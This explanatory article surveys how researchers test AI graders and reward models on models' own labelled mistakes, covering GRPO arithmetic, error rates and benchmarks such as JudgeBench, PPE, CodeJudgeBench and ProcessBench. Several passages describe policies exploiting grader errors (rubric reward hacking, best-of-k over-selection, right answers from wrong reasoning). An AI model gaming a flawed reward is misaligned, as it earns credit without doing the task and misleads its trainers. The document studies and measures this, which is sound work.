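# Testing AI graders on real model mistakes with known labels

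## What it means to test a grader on a model's own mistakes

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes responses to a question, a grader gives each response a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. The grader, which may be a short program, a suite of software tests or a second language model, is also called a verifier, judge, critic or reward model. The policy learns only from the score, so it also learns the grader's errors.

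Builders can look for such errors before training starts by giving the grader responses whose correctness they already know and counting its wrong verdicts. One version of this test uses mined mistakes, which are incorrect responses that models produced on their own, each kept with the evidence that it is wrong. A planted error, by contrast, is a flaw that someone deliberately inserts into a correct response.

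### How training reinforces an accepted mistake

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual training loop in four steps. The policy writes a group of responses to one question. The grader gives each response a raw reward, in the simplest case 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the response's advantage. It then changes the model's parameters to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. The best-known algorithm of this kind is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO).

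If two responses in a group of eight are correct, a perfect grader results in an advantage of 1.73 for each correct response and −0.58 for each incorrect one. If the grader also accepts one of the six mistakes, that mistake and the two correct responses each get an advantage of 1.29, so the update treats all three the same. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of grader error, Gupta and Joshi (2026) make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false positives.

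A grader that pushes a model toward a mistake once will not necessarily make the mistake more common, because it may reject similar responses most other times. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tracked programs with real bugs that weak software tests rewarded during training, and found that the share of such programs did not grow.

### What the grader sees

Graders differ in what they receive along with the response. A reference-based grader receives the question, the response and a reference answer, which the builders hold to be correct. For code, unit tests (inputs paired with the outputs a program should return) play the same role. The grader then compares the response with the reference, but it can still make mistakes. A string-matching program may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2", and language models sometimes reject a list of values because its order differs from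 that of the reference answer.

A reference-free grader receives only the question and the response, and must judge whether the response is right. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much harder this is than grading with a reference answer. Its test set pairs each of 1,000 reasoning questions with one correct and one incorrect model response, labelled by at least two people, so random guessing would score 50%. Twelve language models graded the responses with and without the reference answer. Without it, eleven of the twelve lost between 5.6 and 19 percentage points of accuracy. The best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%.

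Open-ended tasks, such as medical advice, may have no single answer to compare a response with, so builders often supply a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each question. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form. The grader marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weight earned divided by the total weight. With three criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2, a response that meets the first and the last earns 0.7. A criterion can also carry a negative weight, and the response then earns the weight by avoiding what the criterion describes. A grader's mistake on a rubric is usually partial, in that it credits one criterion the response does not meet and makes the reward somewhat too high.

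Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared several candidate graders on responses from the model they were about to train, using a majority vote of three stronger models as the standard. They then trained one policy with a weak candidate and another with a strong one. On medical questions, they tracked the criteria that each policy had just begun to earn credit for. The share of these that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one.

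### One question through the procedure

The method depends on the test builder knowing the right verdict on a response, which the grader must reach unaided. The builder withholds different information from different kinds of grader. A reference-free grader does not see the answer key. A reference-based grader sees the key in the test because it sees it in training, so the builder withholds only the verdict on whether the response agrees with the key. A rubric grader does not see someone else's judgment, often an expert's, on whether the response meets each criterion.

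*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 school math problems. One of them illustrates how to test a grader. Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week, and sixteen people share them equally. How many cookies does each person eat? The answer key gives 6.

Suppose a generator, meaning any model whose responses fill the test set, answers the question 64 times. Of its responses, 48 end in 6, and the remaining 16 are mined mistakes. Some take the eight dozen for eight cookies and get half a cookie each, while others count a single batch and get one and a half. A program compares every final answer with the key and gives it an outcome label, correct or incorrect. The builder keeps four responses of each kind, removes the key, and asks the grader about the eight one at a time. If the grader accepts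 three of the four correct responses and one of the four incorrect ones, it has made one false rejection and one false acceptance. Eight verdicts are far too few to measure a grader's accuracy, so the builder repeats this over hundreds or thousands of questions and adds up the errors.

One of the 48 "correct" responses might reason that two dozen is 24, that there are four batches, and that 24 divided by 4 is 6. The reasoning is nonsense, but the final number is right, so the outcome label is still "correct" and a grader's rejection of the response counts as an error.

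Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, followed this procedure almost exactly, using 4,444 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning. Fifteen models served as both generators and graders. Each model answered each question 64 times, and the researchers kept eight of the responses, four correct and four incorrect where possible. On very hard questions, where a model had produced fewer than four correct responses, they kept all the correct ones and filled the remaining places with incorrect ones. A program did most of the labelling, and a language model then checked for correct answers that the program had missed.

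Teams that need a grader for their own training run tend to test on a much smaller scale. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) chose one grader from five candidates by testing them on 40 responses from the untrained policy. For *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), a project that trains medical models, doctors labelled 200 combinations of question, answer and rubric criterion, and the team compared its small training grader's judgments with those labels. The small grader agreed with the doctors less well than GPT-4.1 did, the larger model the team used for its final evaluation.

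The practice grew out of making training data. Cobbe and colleagues wanted a verifier that could pick the best of many attempted solutions, and to train it they needed solutions marked right or wrong. They had a model write 100 solutions to each of some 7,500 training problems and labelled each solution only by whether its final answer matched the key, acknowledging that flawed reasoning would sometimes be labelled "correct". They also saw early signs of how a policy might exploit a grader. Choosing the verifier's top-rated solution from a larger set improved results up to about 400 solutions, after which results declined, and they attributed the decline to solutions that the verifier wrongly rated highly. A grader test produces and labels solutions in the same way but uses them to examine a grader, so it also depends on the key. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of their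 problems contain serious errors, yet one of the three sample problems they print has one. Six people drink 22 of 36 sodas (9 + 8 + 5), which leaves 14, but the key says 11 because the written solution adds an extra 3 to the number drunk.

### Counting the errors

Two rates describe a grader that accepts or rejects. The false acceptance rate (FAR) is the share of incorrect responses that it accepts. The false rejection rate (FRR) is the share of correct responses that it rejects. Many papers report the complements: the true positive rate is 1 − FRR and the true negative rate is 1 − FAR. Balanced accuracy is the average of these complements, and Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, carries the same information on another scale:

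J = 1 − FAR − FRR = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader that accepts everything has an FRR of zero and an FAR of 100%, so its J is 0, the same as a grader that guesses at random. A negative J means that the grader accepts incorrect responses more often than correct ones. In Rad and colleagues' mathematical model, the sign of J determines whether training reduces or increases mistakes. Ordinary accuracy equals balanced accuracy on a set with equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses, so the fall in Qwen3-32B's accuracy when Yan and colleagues removed the reference answer corresponds to a fall in J from 0.92 to 0.58.

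*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues for these measures over ordinary accuracy because test sets are often lopsided. In one of its examples, two judges screen 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% are violations. The first judge catches 76% of the violations and correctly clears 85% of the other responses, while the second catches 57% and clears 92%. The second has the higher ordinary accuracy, 90% against 85%, because most of the responses are harmless. The first has the higher balanced accuracy, 81% against 75%. The paper also objects to choosing judges by correlation, the measure used in *Eat Your Precision*, because correlation measures consistency with another rater rather than accuracy against a known truth.

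Published error rates need careful reading because their denominators vary. Mahmoud and colleagues report a false-positive figure of 37.1% on medical rubrics for Qwen3-30B-A3B, one of their candidate graders. This figure, the false-negative figure and the agreement rate add up to 100%, so it is a share of all judgments. The FAR is a share of only the criteria that responses failed to meet, so it must be higher.

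### Why a balanced set understates the problem

FAR and FRR do not depend on how many responses in the test set are correct. The share of rewarded responses that deserve their reward does. If p is the pass rate, the probability that a single sampled response is correct, then

share of accepted responses that are correct = p(1 − FRR) / [p(1 − FRR) + (1 − p)FAR]

Suppose a grader with an FAR of 10% and an FRR of 5% (J = 0.85) scores 1,000 responses.

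| Correct responses among the 1,000 | Correct and accepted | Incorrect and accepted | Share of accepted responses that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 50 | 90% |
| 200 | 190 | 80 | 70% |
| 100 | 95 | 90 | 51% |
| 20 | 19 | 98 | 16% |

The first row shows the result on a balanced test set. The third row shows the result for training on questions that the policy gets right 10% of the time, where almost half of the rewards would go to mistakes. You can't tell this from J alone, because a grader with the two rates swapped, an FAR of 5% and an FRR of 10%, has the same J, but 67% of the responses it accepts on those questions are correct.

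A grader's false accepts do more harm on hard questions because GRPO compares responses within a group. If the policy answers a question correctly one time in ten, 43% of groups of eight responses contain no correct one. A perfect grader would score every response in such a group zero, and the policy would learn nothing from it. If the grader has an FAR of 10% and its errors are independent, it accepts at least one wrong response in 57% of these groups. When it accepts exactly one, that response gets an advantage of 2.65, and the update reinforces a wrong answer.

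### Where researchers disagree

The arithmetic is common ground. The disputes concern where the mistakes should come from and whose verdict on them should count.

Some researchers think answer keys and unit tests are enough. Zhou and colleagues take all their labels from keys, which makes it practical to use thousands of questions, and they expect their findings to extend to any field where correctness can be checked reliably. Others think experts must read the steps, because the sound and nonsensical solutions to the cookie problem get the same label from an answer key. Some datasets do have a human label on every step, but *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) describes such labelling as too slow to be feasible, so many groups generate step labels automatically.

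A third position is that planted errors are acceptable for testing graders. Whoever corrupts a correct solution knows that the result is wrong, and usually where, without paying anyone to read it. Gupta and Joshi cite one such test, in which AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of the corrupted solutions but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. The main question is whether it would accept as few of the wrong solutions that a model produces on its own.

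The strictest view is that only the current policy's outputs count. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of responses, whereas the policy's responses change throughout training. They recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Zhou and colleagues found that stronger generators made mistakes that were harder for graders to detect, which is a reason to take this view seriously.

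## The case for letting answer keys and unit tests label the mistakes

With answer keys and unit tests, a program can label thousands of responses for little more than the cost of generating them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) labelled 81,760 responses this way, without expert annotators or a language model as judge. With that many labels, a builder can measure a grader's errors separately for each subject and each level of difficulty. The few dozen or few hundred responses that a training team labels by hand are too few for this.

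Reliability is another argument, besides cost. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) doubt that crowd workers can judge difficult responses reliably. Faced with a long proof or program and little time, people may choose the response that looks more plausible or is simply longer. Tan and colleagues propose judging responses first by whether they do what the question asks, then by correctness, and by style only when both responses are correct. If the question is the capital of Spain, "Barcelona" beats the true but irrelevant "1+1=2" because it at least attempts an answer. When responses do address the question, a key settles whether they are correct, regardless of how well they read.

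Polling several language models instead of people is still a poor substitute for an answer key when judging which final answer is correct. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 models compare pairs of responses, both overall and on single attributes. When two models preferred different responses overall, they agreed 91.5% of the time about which was more harmful, but only 66% of the time about which had the more correct final answer.

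Frick and colleagues also argue that planted errors reflect someone's idea of what errors look like, while mined mistakes are "unforced", meaning that the model really makes them in that form, and resemble those the grader will be used on in training.

### How JudgeBench builds its pairs

JudgeBench consists of 350 pairs of responses. Each pair has one correct and one incorrect response to the same question, and the grader must pick the correct one without seeing the answer key.

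The questions come from existing collections that are hard and include a way to check answers. MMLU-Pro supplies college-level exam questions in 14 disciplines, with up to ten options each. LiveBench supplies reasoning puzzles and competition mathematics, and its maintainers release new questions every month to keep them out of training data. LiveCodeBench supplies programming-contest problems with unit tests.

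OpenAI's GPT-4o then answered each question several times. For the exam questions, Tan and colleagues drew 100 from each discipline, 1,400 in all, and collected five responses to each. They kept a question only if GPT-4o had answered it both correctly and incorrectly. This left 347 questions, from which they took 11 per discipline. They needed this filter because each pair requires one correct and one incorrect response, but they also rely on it to make the test hard. They reason that a model that cannot answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

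The checking program marked some correct answers wrong because of formatting slips. One multiple-choice question told the model to write the letter of its answer five times. GPT-4o chose the correct option, I, but wrote "IIIIi", and the program marked the response wrong. If this response had been used as the incorrect one in a pair, a grader could have passed by noticing the odd formatting. The researchers therefore gave each response and the answer key to a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether the answer was right regardless of format. They discarded every response on which it disagreed with the program. The two agreed on 97.7% of GPT-4o's exam responses, and the researchers read the disagreements and found that formatting had caused them.

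The finished set has 154 pairs on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding. The correct responses average 562 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and the incorrect ones 561, so a grader gains nothing overall from preferring long responses.

Graders often favour a response because of its position, so Tan and colleagues present every pair twice, in both orders. A grader gets credit if it picks the correct response both times, or picks it once and declares a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts count as errors. Under this rule, a grader that chose at random each time would score 25%, and one that always chose the first response would score zero. Tan and colleagues instead use a baseline of 50%, which is what a grader would score if it chose a response arbitrarily but chose the same one in both orders. Some graders scored far below 50%. PandaLM,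 a small model trained to compare responses, scored 13%, largely because it declared a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts.

The set is so small that each coding pair is worth 2.4 points of the coding score. As a check, the researchers enlarged the knowledge portion from 154 to 770 pairs. Six models kept the same ranking, but their scores moved by up to four points.

### Thirty-two attempts at each question

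Frick and colleagues wanted to predict which reward model would work best in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where a reward model trained on people's preferences supplies the score. Half of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 human votes on pairs of responses. The other half contains correct and incorrect responses that models produced, labeled by answer keys and unit tests.

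For the correctness half, they used five existing benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short Python programs) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check). They had four generators answer up to 500 questions from each benchmark 32 times, producing up to 16,000 responses per generator and benchmark. The generators were Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9b-it, Claude-3-Haiku and GPT-4o-mini. For each generator, they normally kept only the questions it answered correctly between 10% and 90% of the time, or 4 to 28 times out of 32, but they made exceptions for benchmarks with few usable questions. They then selected up to 128 of the remaining questions per generator and benchmark, for a total of 2,555.

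The upper cut removes questions that are too easy. The lower cut is meant to remove lucky guesses, because a model that picks the right option only once or twice in 32 attempts was probably guessing. The lower cut works better on benchmarks with more answer options. Blind guessing among ten options gets about three of 32 right, just below the limit. Blind guessing among the four options of a GPQA question gets about eight right, so the filter keeps most GPQA questions on which the generator knows nothing.

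Frick and colleagues have 32 labelled responses to each question, so they can test reward models on more than choices between two responses. One measure is the best-of-k curve. For each k from 1 to 32, they draw k responses at random, take the one that the reward model scores highest, and record how often it is correct. If 8 of the 32 responses to a question are correct, a reward model that scored at random would select a correct one 25% of the time at every k. A perfect reward model would also start at 25%, but would reach 70% at k = 4 and 100% at k = 25, because any 25 responses must include a correct one. Real reward models do worse than this, and their curves can decline as k grows, as Cobbe and colleagues saw with their verifier. On MBPP-Plus, the curves of many reward models declined within 32 responses.

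They summarize each curve by its highest point, its value at k = 32, and an error:

error = (1/32) Σₖ E[(g(selected response) − g(best response available))²], for k = 1 to 32

Here g is 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, so the squared difference is 1 only when the draw contains a correct response but the reward model selects an incorrect one. The error is the average frequency of such misses.

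A second measure, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, shows how well the scores separate correct from incorrect responses. Setting a threshold on the scores turns a reward model into a grader that accepts or rejects responses, and each threshold has its own FAR and FRR. The ROC curve plots 1 − FRR against FAR for every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so random scoring would give about 0.5. Frick and colleagues first rescale each question's scores to run from 0 to 1, because a reward model's raw scores may be high on one question and low on another for reasons unrelated to correctness.

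Language models that compare responses cannot easily rank 32 at once, so Frick and colleagues drew five pairs of responses to each question and counted how often the grader preferred the correct one. In 2024 the reward model Athene-RM-70B had the best average over the five benchmarks, at 69%, and Claude 3.5 averaged 68%. Claude 3.5 reached 86% on mathematics, but no grader exceeded 63% on graduate science.

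The same experiment included a baseline that rewards only length. It scored between 48% and 52% on four of the benchmarks, which supports the claim that these labels are independent of style. But on MBPP-Plus it scored 31%. Ties aside, a grader that always chose the shorter program would have scored about 69%, not far below the best reward model's 74%. Cao and colleagues also found that the more verbose response tended to be the wrong one in pairs from PPE's best-of-k data. Even when an answer key assigns labels without regard to style, a generator's mistakes can differ in style from its correct responses, and a grader can score well by detecting that difference.

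### Labelling programs by running them

*CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the same method for code on a larger scale. The researchers started with 1,055 contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025. Seven models, including Gemini-2.5-Pro and Claude-3.7-Sonnet, wrote several programs for each problem. The researchers labelled a program good if it passed every unit test and bad otherwise. They paired one good program with one bad one at random, and dropped problems on which a model's programs were all good or all bad. They also returned failed programs to three of the models with the error message, and paired successful repairs with failed ones. The same three models also predicted the output a correct program should return for a given input, and the grader had to recognize the right prediction. The result is 5,352 pairs: 2,103 for new programs, 2,409 for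 repairs and 840 for predicted outputs.

The graders could not run the code. Jiang and colleagues showed them each pair in both orders and averaged the two results, so guessing scores 50%. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best of the 26 graders, averaging 82% over the three tasks, while models that did not reason at length before answering stayed below 60%. Reversing the order of the programs changed some graders' accuracy by up to 14 points.

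A side experiment is more relevant to training than these scores, because in GRPO the grader usually scores each response separately, whereas JudgeBench and CodeJudgeBench let it compare two. When Jiang and colleagues had ten models rate each new program on its own from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs ended in ties. QwQ-32B picked the working program 77% of the time when it saw both, but when it rated them separately, it scored the working program higher in only 46% of pairs and gave both the same score in 47%. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored the broken program higher in 31% of pairs and the working one higher in 21%. In training, a tie means the policy earns the same reward for a broken program as for a working one. The labels in these sets are just as useful for testing a grader on one response at a time, and a builder who needs a reward should use them that way.

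### One generator or several

All the responses in JudgeBench's main set come from GPT-4o. Tan and colleagues decided against pooling responses from several models and pairing any correct one with any incorrect one. A weak model's mistakes may be too easy to spot, and models have recognizable styles, so a grader might judge a response by its author rather than its correctness. Language models also tend to favour their own writing. In a mixed pair, this would help a grader when its own response was correct and hurt it when that response was wrong.

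Using one model to generate all the answers removes these clues but puts that model at a disadvantage as a grader. The filter keeps questions that GPT-4o answers correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others, and other models may not be inconsistent on the same ones. To measure this bias, Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs with Claude-3.5-Sonnet as the generator.

| Grader | Pairs written by GPT-4o | Pairs written by Claude-3.5-Sonnet |
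|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

Claude leads GPT-4o by eight points on GPT-4o's pairs and trails it by nine on Claude's pairs, so which of the two looks like the better grader depends on which one generated the pairs. Since GPT-4o also did slightly worse on Claude's pairs than on its own, Tan and colleagues infer that Claude is the stronger reasoner and writes pairs that are harder for all graders. The gaps between the other models were similar on both sets, so a set from a single generator can be used to rank graders other than that generator.

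Claude's pairs are still harder than GPT-4o's for newer graders. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, Subramanian (2026) ran four of them on both sets. They scored 81% to 85% on GPT-4o's pairs and 74% to 78% on Claude's.

The choice of generator matters even more for code. On the new-program task in CodeJudgeBench, twelve graders averaged 79% on programs by Claude-3.7-Sonnet, 69% on those by Gemini-2.5-Flash and 62% on those by Gemini-2.5-Pro. Part of this gap comes from the filter, which keeps different problems for each generator. A strong model fails only on hard problems, so its pairs combine subtle bugs with difficult problems.

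The three generators were also among the twelve graders, and each did worst on its own programs relative to the average, though the gap varied. Claude-3.7-Sonnet was one point below average on Gemini-2.5-Pro's programs and six below on its own. Gemini-2.5-Pro was about eleven points above average on both its own programs and Claude's, so it showed almost none of the bias that Tan and colleagues found.

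Someone about to train a policy may want this bias. If the grader is a copy of the policy or a closely related model, a set built from the policy's own responses tests the blind spots they share. A set from another model could greatly overstate the grader's accuracy, as GPT-4o's pairs did for Claude-3.5-Sonnet. For a public ranking of graders, several generators are better, as long as each pair comes from one model and scores are available separately for each generator. PPE and CodeJudgeBench both sample this way, which keeps most of JudgeBench's protection against stylistic clues and shows how much a grader's accuracy depends on which model made the mistakes.

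### Scores from 2024 to 2026

JudgeBench's main finding, when it was published, was that graders performed poorly. GPT-4o scored 51% when it gave only a verdict and 57% when it wrote its own answer first. The best reward model scored 64%, the same as Claude-3.5-Sonnet. Models that reason at length before answering have since scored much higher.

| Grader | Score on GPT-4o's 350 pairs | Reported by |
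|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | Tan and colleagues |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 64.3% | Tan and colleagues |
| o1-preview | 75.4% | Tan and colleagues |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 80.9% | Tan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 84.4% | Subramanian |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 93.1% | Subramanian |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 94.7% | Subramanian |

Subramanian also cites a score of 93.1% for GPT-6 from *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026). The older and newer scores were calculated differently, because Subramanian averages a grader's probabilities over the two orders instead of counting contradictory verdicts as errors. This makes little difference at the top of the table, because the two graders that reasoned changed their verdict on fewer than 3% of pairs when the order changed.

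Opus 5.5 misjudges about 19 of the 350 pairs, so a few wrong answer keys could explain much of the remaining difference between the best graders. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, a quarter of GPT-6's errors on JudgeBench and 68% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's came with a confidence of at least 90%. Either wrong answer keys or persuasive mistakes in the responses would produce such confident errors.

The scores rose largely because models became better at answering the questions. Tan and colleagues had four models solve the JudgeBench questions and judge the pairs, and the two accuracies were usually close. GPT-4o solved 55% of the questions and judged 57% of the pairs correctly, while Claude-3.5-Sonnet solved 65% and judged 64% correctly. The two accuracies differed more within individual subjects. Claude solved 88% of the coding problems but judged only 64% of the coding pairs correctly, and GPT-4o solved 59%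 of the mathematics problems but judged 75% of those pairs correctly.

Subramanian's experiments support this explanation. Fourteen "decision models", which return a probability for a fixed set of options without writing out reasoning, scored between 67% and 85% on JudgeBench unaided. Given a short reference answer from GPT-5.6, eleven of them scored between 90% and 93%, about as well as GPT-5.6 with reasoning. JudgeBench therefore mostly measures whether a grader can solve the question. That is the right test for a grader that works without reference answers, but a builder who will supply them in training learns little from it.

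Something similar has happened with PPE. Subramanian took a sample of its questions with 16 responses each and looked at those with a single correct answer. Opus 5.5 gave its highest score to a correct response on 94.6% of them, GPT-5.6 with reasoning on 91.2%, and GPT-5.6 without reasoning on only 74.4%. Smaller reward models have more room to improve, and researchers still test them on both JudgeBench and PPE. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) includes both among its benchmarks. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does too, and its training method raised a reward model's average over six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%.

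### What a correct answer can hide

Critics of outcome labels object that a response can reach the right final answer through wrong reasoning, as in the cookie problem. When such a response is part of a pair, the label favours graders that look only at the final answer over those that read the steps. Labels for programs have a similar weakness, because unit tests can miss a bug.

JudgeBench is more vulnerable to lucky guesses than PPE because its filter requires only one correct response. A model that guesses blindly among ten options will be right at least once in five attempts 41% of the time, and the question then enters the pool with a response that is correct only by chance. GPT-4o presumably knew something about most of the questions, so the real share of such pairs is probably much lower, but neither the answer key nor the second check by GPT-4o-mini would detect them.

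Defenders can reply that much reinforcement learning on mathematics and code rewards only the final answer anyway. If so, a grader that predicts whether an answer matches the key does exactly what the builder wants, however the policy reached that answer. The reply is sound, but a builder who has a key can use it directly as the reward and doesn't need a reference-free grader. Such a grader is most useful for tasks without a key, such as proofs, where the reasoning is itself the answer. Keyed questions are a good stand-in for these tasks only if models seldom reach right answers by wrong steps, and someone has to read the steps to find out how often that happens.

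## The case for having experts read every step

Models do write solutions like the nonsensical one to the cookie problem. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GSM8K. Tyrion goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. How many masks does he use every two days? A model multiplied three by two to get six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", and doubled six to get 12. The final answer is right, so the response is labelled correct when checked against an answer key, but researchers who favour expert labels want a grader to reject it.

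Uesato and colleagues therefore measured two error rates. The final-answer error rate is the share of problems a model gets wrong. The trace error rate is the share of its right-answer solutions in which a human reader finds a wrong step. They compared a model trained to imitate human-written solutions with one trained on its own solutions, selected only for reaching the right answer. The final-answer error rates were close, at 22.3% and 23.5%, but the trace error rates, which an answer key cannot measure, were 11.4% and 19.8%. The trace figures are noisy because each comes from 200 solutions and the readers often disagreed.

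### Marking the first mistake

To collect step labels for training, Uesato and colleagues gave annotators a problem, the reference solution from GSM8K and a model's solution. They asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the model would have to undo to reach the correct solution. Every step before the marked one counts as correct, and the marked step and everything after it count as incorrect.

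Only 21 of 91 candidates passed the entry test, which required them to find the first mistake in at least three of four solutions. The researchers then had a fifth of the problems labelled twice and dropped all the work of four annotators who agreed with their colleagues less than 75% of the time. They also dropped problems that annotators found ambiguous. In all, they removed about 20% of the data, which left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

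In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI collected step labels on a much larger scale. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems from MATH. Annotators labelled steps as positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step is reasonable, correct and easy to check. A positive step also makes progress towards the solution, and any other step is negative. For most of the project, annotators stopped at the first negative step. To qualify, they had to match the researchers' labels on at least 75% of 30 test questions, so PRM800K surely contains some wrong labels.

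Lightman and colleagues chose "convincing wrong-answer" solutions for annotators to label. These end in a wrong answer but get a high score from the best grader available at the time. In each of ten rounds, the generator wrote many solutions to every problem, the grader scored them, and annotators received the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers. The researchers then retrained the grader on the new labels. These labels taught the grader more than labels on obvious blunders would have, because it had misjudged at least one step in every solution the annotators saw. In a simulation with a large grader standing in for the annotators, each label was about 2.6 times as useful for training when solutions were selected this way rather than at random.

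The same choices make PRM800K less suitable for testing. Only 13% of the solutions from the ten rounds end in the right answer, so few are cases that an answer key mislabels. Using a grader to select solutions also exaggerates that grader's FAR. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, count only 90 solutions in PRM800K's test data as usable for testing whether a grader can find errors. Most of the others break off at the first mistake, so a grader could find it by always choosing the last step.

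PRM800K helped show that right answers with wrong reasoning matter for training graders. Lightman and colleagues trained small graders on identical solutions with three kinds of label: a verdict on each step, a verdict on the whole solution, and a check of the final answer. A large grader trained on PRM800K supplied the first two, because human labels would have cost too much. The small graders then had to pick a correct solution out of 500. Those trained on step verdicts did best, and those trained on whole-solution verdicts did noticeably better than those trained on final-answer checks. Lightman and colleagues attribute the gap between whole-solution verdicts and final-answer checks to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning, though they think MATH may have unusually many of these.

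### How often a right answer hides a wrong step

Zheng and colleagues built ProcessBench to test graders. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote its 3,400 solutions to problems from four collections. Models divide their solutions into steps differently, so the researchers had another model divide them again so that each step was a complete piece of reasoning. Annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the earliest error in each solution.

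One problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The model correctly reduced 568° to 208°. In its third step, it used the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which leads to 28 instead of the correct answer, 152. The annotators marked this step as an error.

Comparing the final answer with an answer key would have caught that mistake, because the final answer is wrong. Zheng and colleagues also had annotators read solutions with correct final answers, to find out what this check misses.

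| Source of the problems | Solutions with the right final answer | Of these, solutions with a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH (competitions) | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiads) | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiads) | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

Suppose a grader reads every step perfectly and rejects any solution with a mistake. If the solutions were labelled by comparing their final answers with an answer key, its apparent FRR would be 3.5% on GSM8K and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. Its J on Omni-MATH would be 0.48, while a program that only compared final answers with the key would have a J of 1. A key is a reasonable substitute for reading the steps in school mathematics, but about half of the olympiad solutions it labels correct contain a mistake.

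Zheng and colleagues put as many right final answers as wrong ones in each collection, so the overall share of flawed solutions does not measure how often models make mistakes. This balance does not directly affect the 51.8%, which covers only solutions with right final answers. However, the team also avoided drawing too many solutions from the strongest or weakest models, so the figure is an average over a chosen mix. No model had a notably higher rate than the others, and all of them did worse on harder problems. These were open models from 2024, and current models may well make fewer such errors.

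The definition of an error includes missing conditions and missing justifications as well as false statements, so some of the 259 solutions may contain nothing false, only a claim that the model should have proved. The annotators did not record the type of error, so nobody can separate these solutions from the ones with false statements. Missing conditions and justifications are failures in a proof, though a builder who rewards short answers may not mind them.

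### The first error or every step

After the model in the cosine example had gone wrong, it wrote that cos(−28°) = cos 28°, which is true but doesn't help solve the problem. Zheng and colleagues consider it ambiguous whether a step like this is correct, so they label only the first error. Lightman and colleagues did the same for a practical reason. A reader has to find one mistake to show that a solution is wrong, so labeling the steps up to that mistake takes hardly any more work than judging the solution as a whole.

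Researchers do not agree on what makes a step correct. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) notes that the literature had no formal definition and proposes one in which any incorrect step guarantees a wrong final answer. Under that definition, the claim that there are two days in a day would count as correct, as would every error that Zheng and colleagues found in solutions that reached the right answer.

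In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts label every step. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each answer 80 recent problems from ten olympiads. Most of the problems asked for a proof or another open-ended answer. After removing badly formatted responses, they had 200 responses with 1,860 steps in total. Graders did much worse on this set than on ProcessBench.

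Annotators must mark any step built on an error as wrong. If the first step says that 1 + 1 = 3 and the second adds 5 to get 8, both are wrong, even though 3 + 5 is 8. A step that does not depend on the error can still be correct. When a proof leaves out a case, there may be no false step to mark, so annotators mark the conclusion instead. They must also check that any theorem the model cites applies. In one response, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general result but proved it for only one input. The experts rejected the step, while Seed-OSS-36B, an open model acting as the grader, accepted it.

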